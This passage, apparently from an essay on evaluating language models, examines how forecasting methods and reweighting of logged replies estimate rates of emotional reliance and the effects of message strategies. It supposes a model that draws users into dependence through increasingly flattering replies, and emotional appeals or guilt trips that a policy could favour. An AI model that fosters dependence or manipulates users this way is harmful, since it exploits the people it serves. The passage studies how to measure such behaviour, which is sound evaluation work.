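Emotional reliance is the category closest to manipulation, and the GPT-5.4 forecast for it was too low by a factor of three. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate, but GPT-5.4's real rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues list these figures in an appendix and do not discuss the error. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since a forecast of 10.6 per 100,000 from 200,000 replies would have a standard error of only about 2.3. The gap may come from the same software differences that affected other categories, or from how people used the new model.

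The method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a dependent relationship develops. Even if the prefix comes from the middle of a long conversation, the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the candidate gradually draws a user in over 20 messages, each slightly more flattering than the last, the simulation never reaches the later ones. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they report this for their categories in general, not separately for emotional reliance.

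OpenAI has a separate test for emotional reliance that uses long conversations, with a simulated user responding to each of the model's replies. According to the GPT-5.5 report, some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. But these conversations are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, and a language model again simulates the person.

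The prefixes have the same weakness as the contexts in a one-step estimate, because they come from people who were using the old model. OpenAI says a major concern is that users may adapt to what a new model can do and so change the conversations it receives. Replacing GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4's caused smaller errors than the software did, which suggests that people did not change their use much between those two versions. But the researchers measured real rates only from one to three weeks after release, and the full effect of advertising on Pandora's listeners took months to appear. The researchers also caution that these results do not show that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do.

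OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A harmful failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Reweighting the logged replies

Deployment Simulation discards the logged responses, which are the log's only evidence of how people reacted. To use them to evaluate a new model, an evaluator needs importance weights, and the obvious choice is to treat each whole reply as one action. A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, so the reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Its weight is therefore a product of hundreds of ratios, much like the weight of a long user history.

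Suppose two models' probabilities for each word typically differ by about 20%, in either direction and independently from one word to the next. For 200-word replies, the effective sample size is roughly 0.03% of the log, so a million logged replies would give about as much information as 340 replies from the new model. If the old model could never have produced a particular reply, reweighting the log cannot show how users would respond to it.

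Sometimes the new policy changes only the prompt given to the model. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, study systems that choose a prompt for each user, pass it to an unchanged language model, and record whether the user clicks on the resulting sentence. Because the model is unchanged, a given prompt produces a given sentence with the same probability under both policies. That probability cancels, so the weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the prompt divided by the old policy's.

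With many prompts, the weights can still be as large as for a big catalogue. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce them by grouping similar sentences, whichever prompt produced them, much as marginalised IPS groups items by their descriptions. On a benchmark that simulates personalised film descriptions, they report a fivefold increase in the resulting policy's performance, but this doesn't show how accurately the policy's value could be estimated.

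A setting called the bandwidth determines how similar two sentences must be to be grouped together. A wide bandwidth could hide the guilt trip in "Please don't let this film down" by grouping it with "You might enjoy this film".

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's rankings of several logged replies, instead of clicks, to estimate without a new study how human raters would judge another model. It improves on a simple use of IPS by weighting the set of replies regardless of their order.

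Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, point out that for complex actions like text, the old system covers only a "vanishingly small subset" of the possibilities in each context. Their method, PolicyLift, learns to sort logged replies into a few groups that represent broad strategies. It then learns which group works best in each context, choosing only among groups that the old system used with at least a minimum probability. To write a reply, it has the old system generate drafts until one falls into the chosen group.

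Suppose 10% of the old system's reminders to lapsed users are emotional appeals, and 20% of the people who receive these appeals click. A policy that always sends an emotional appeal could have the old system redraft each reminder until it produces one, which would take about ten drafts on average. The log would give the correct click rate for this policy, 20%, because the old system still writes every message, so the mix of emotional appeals stays the same.

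If a new model wrote more skilful appeals and 40% of people clicked, the estimate would still be 0.20. Schweisthal and colleagues call this difference the deployment gap. They prove that it is zero when the old system keeps writing the replies, or when every reply in a group works equally well. A company replacing its model doesn't meet the first condition, and it can't check the second from its log, because nobody has responded to the new model's messages.
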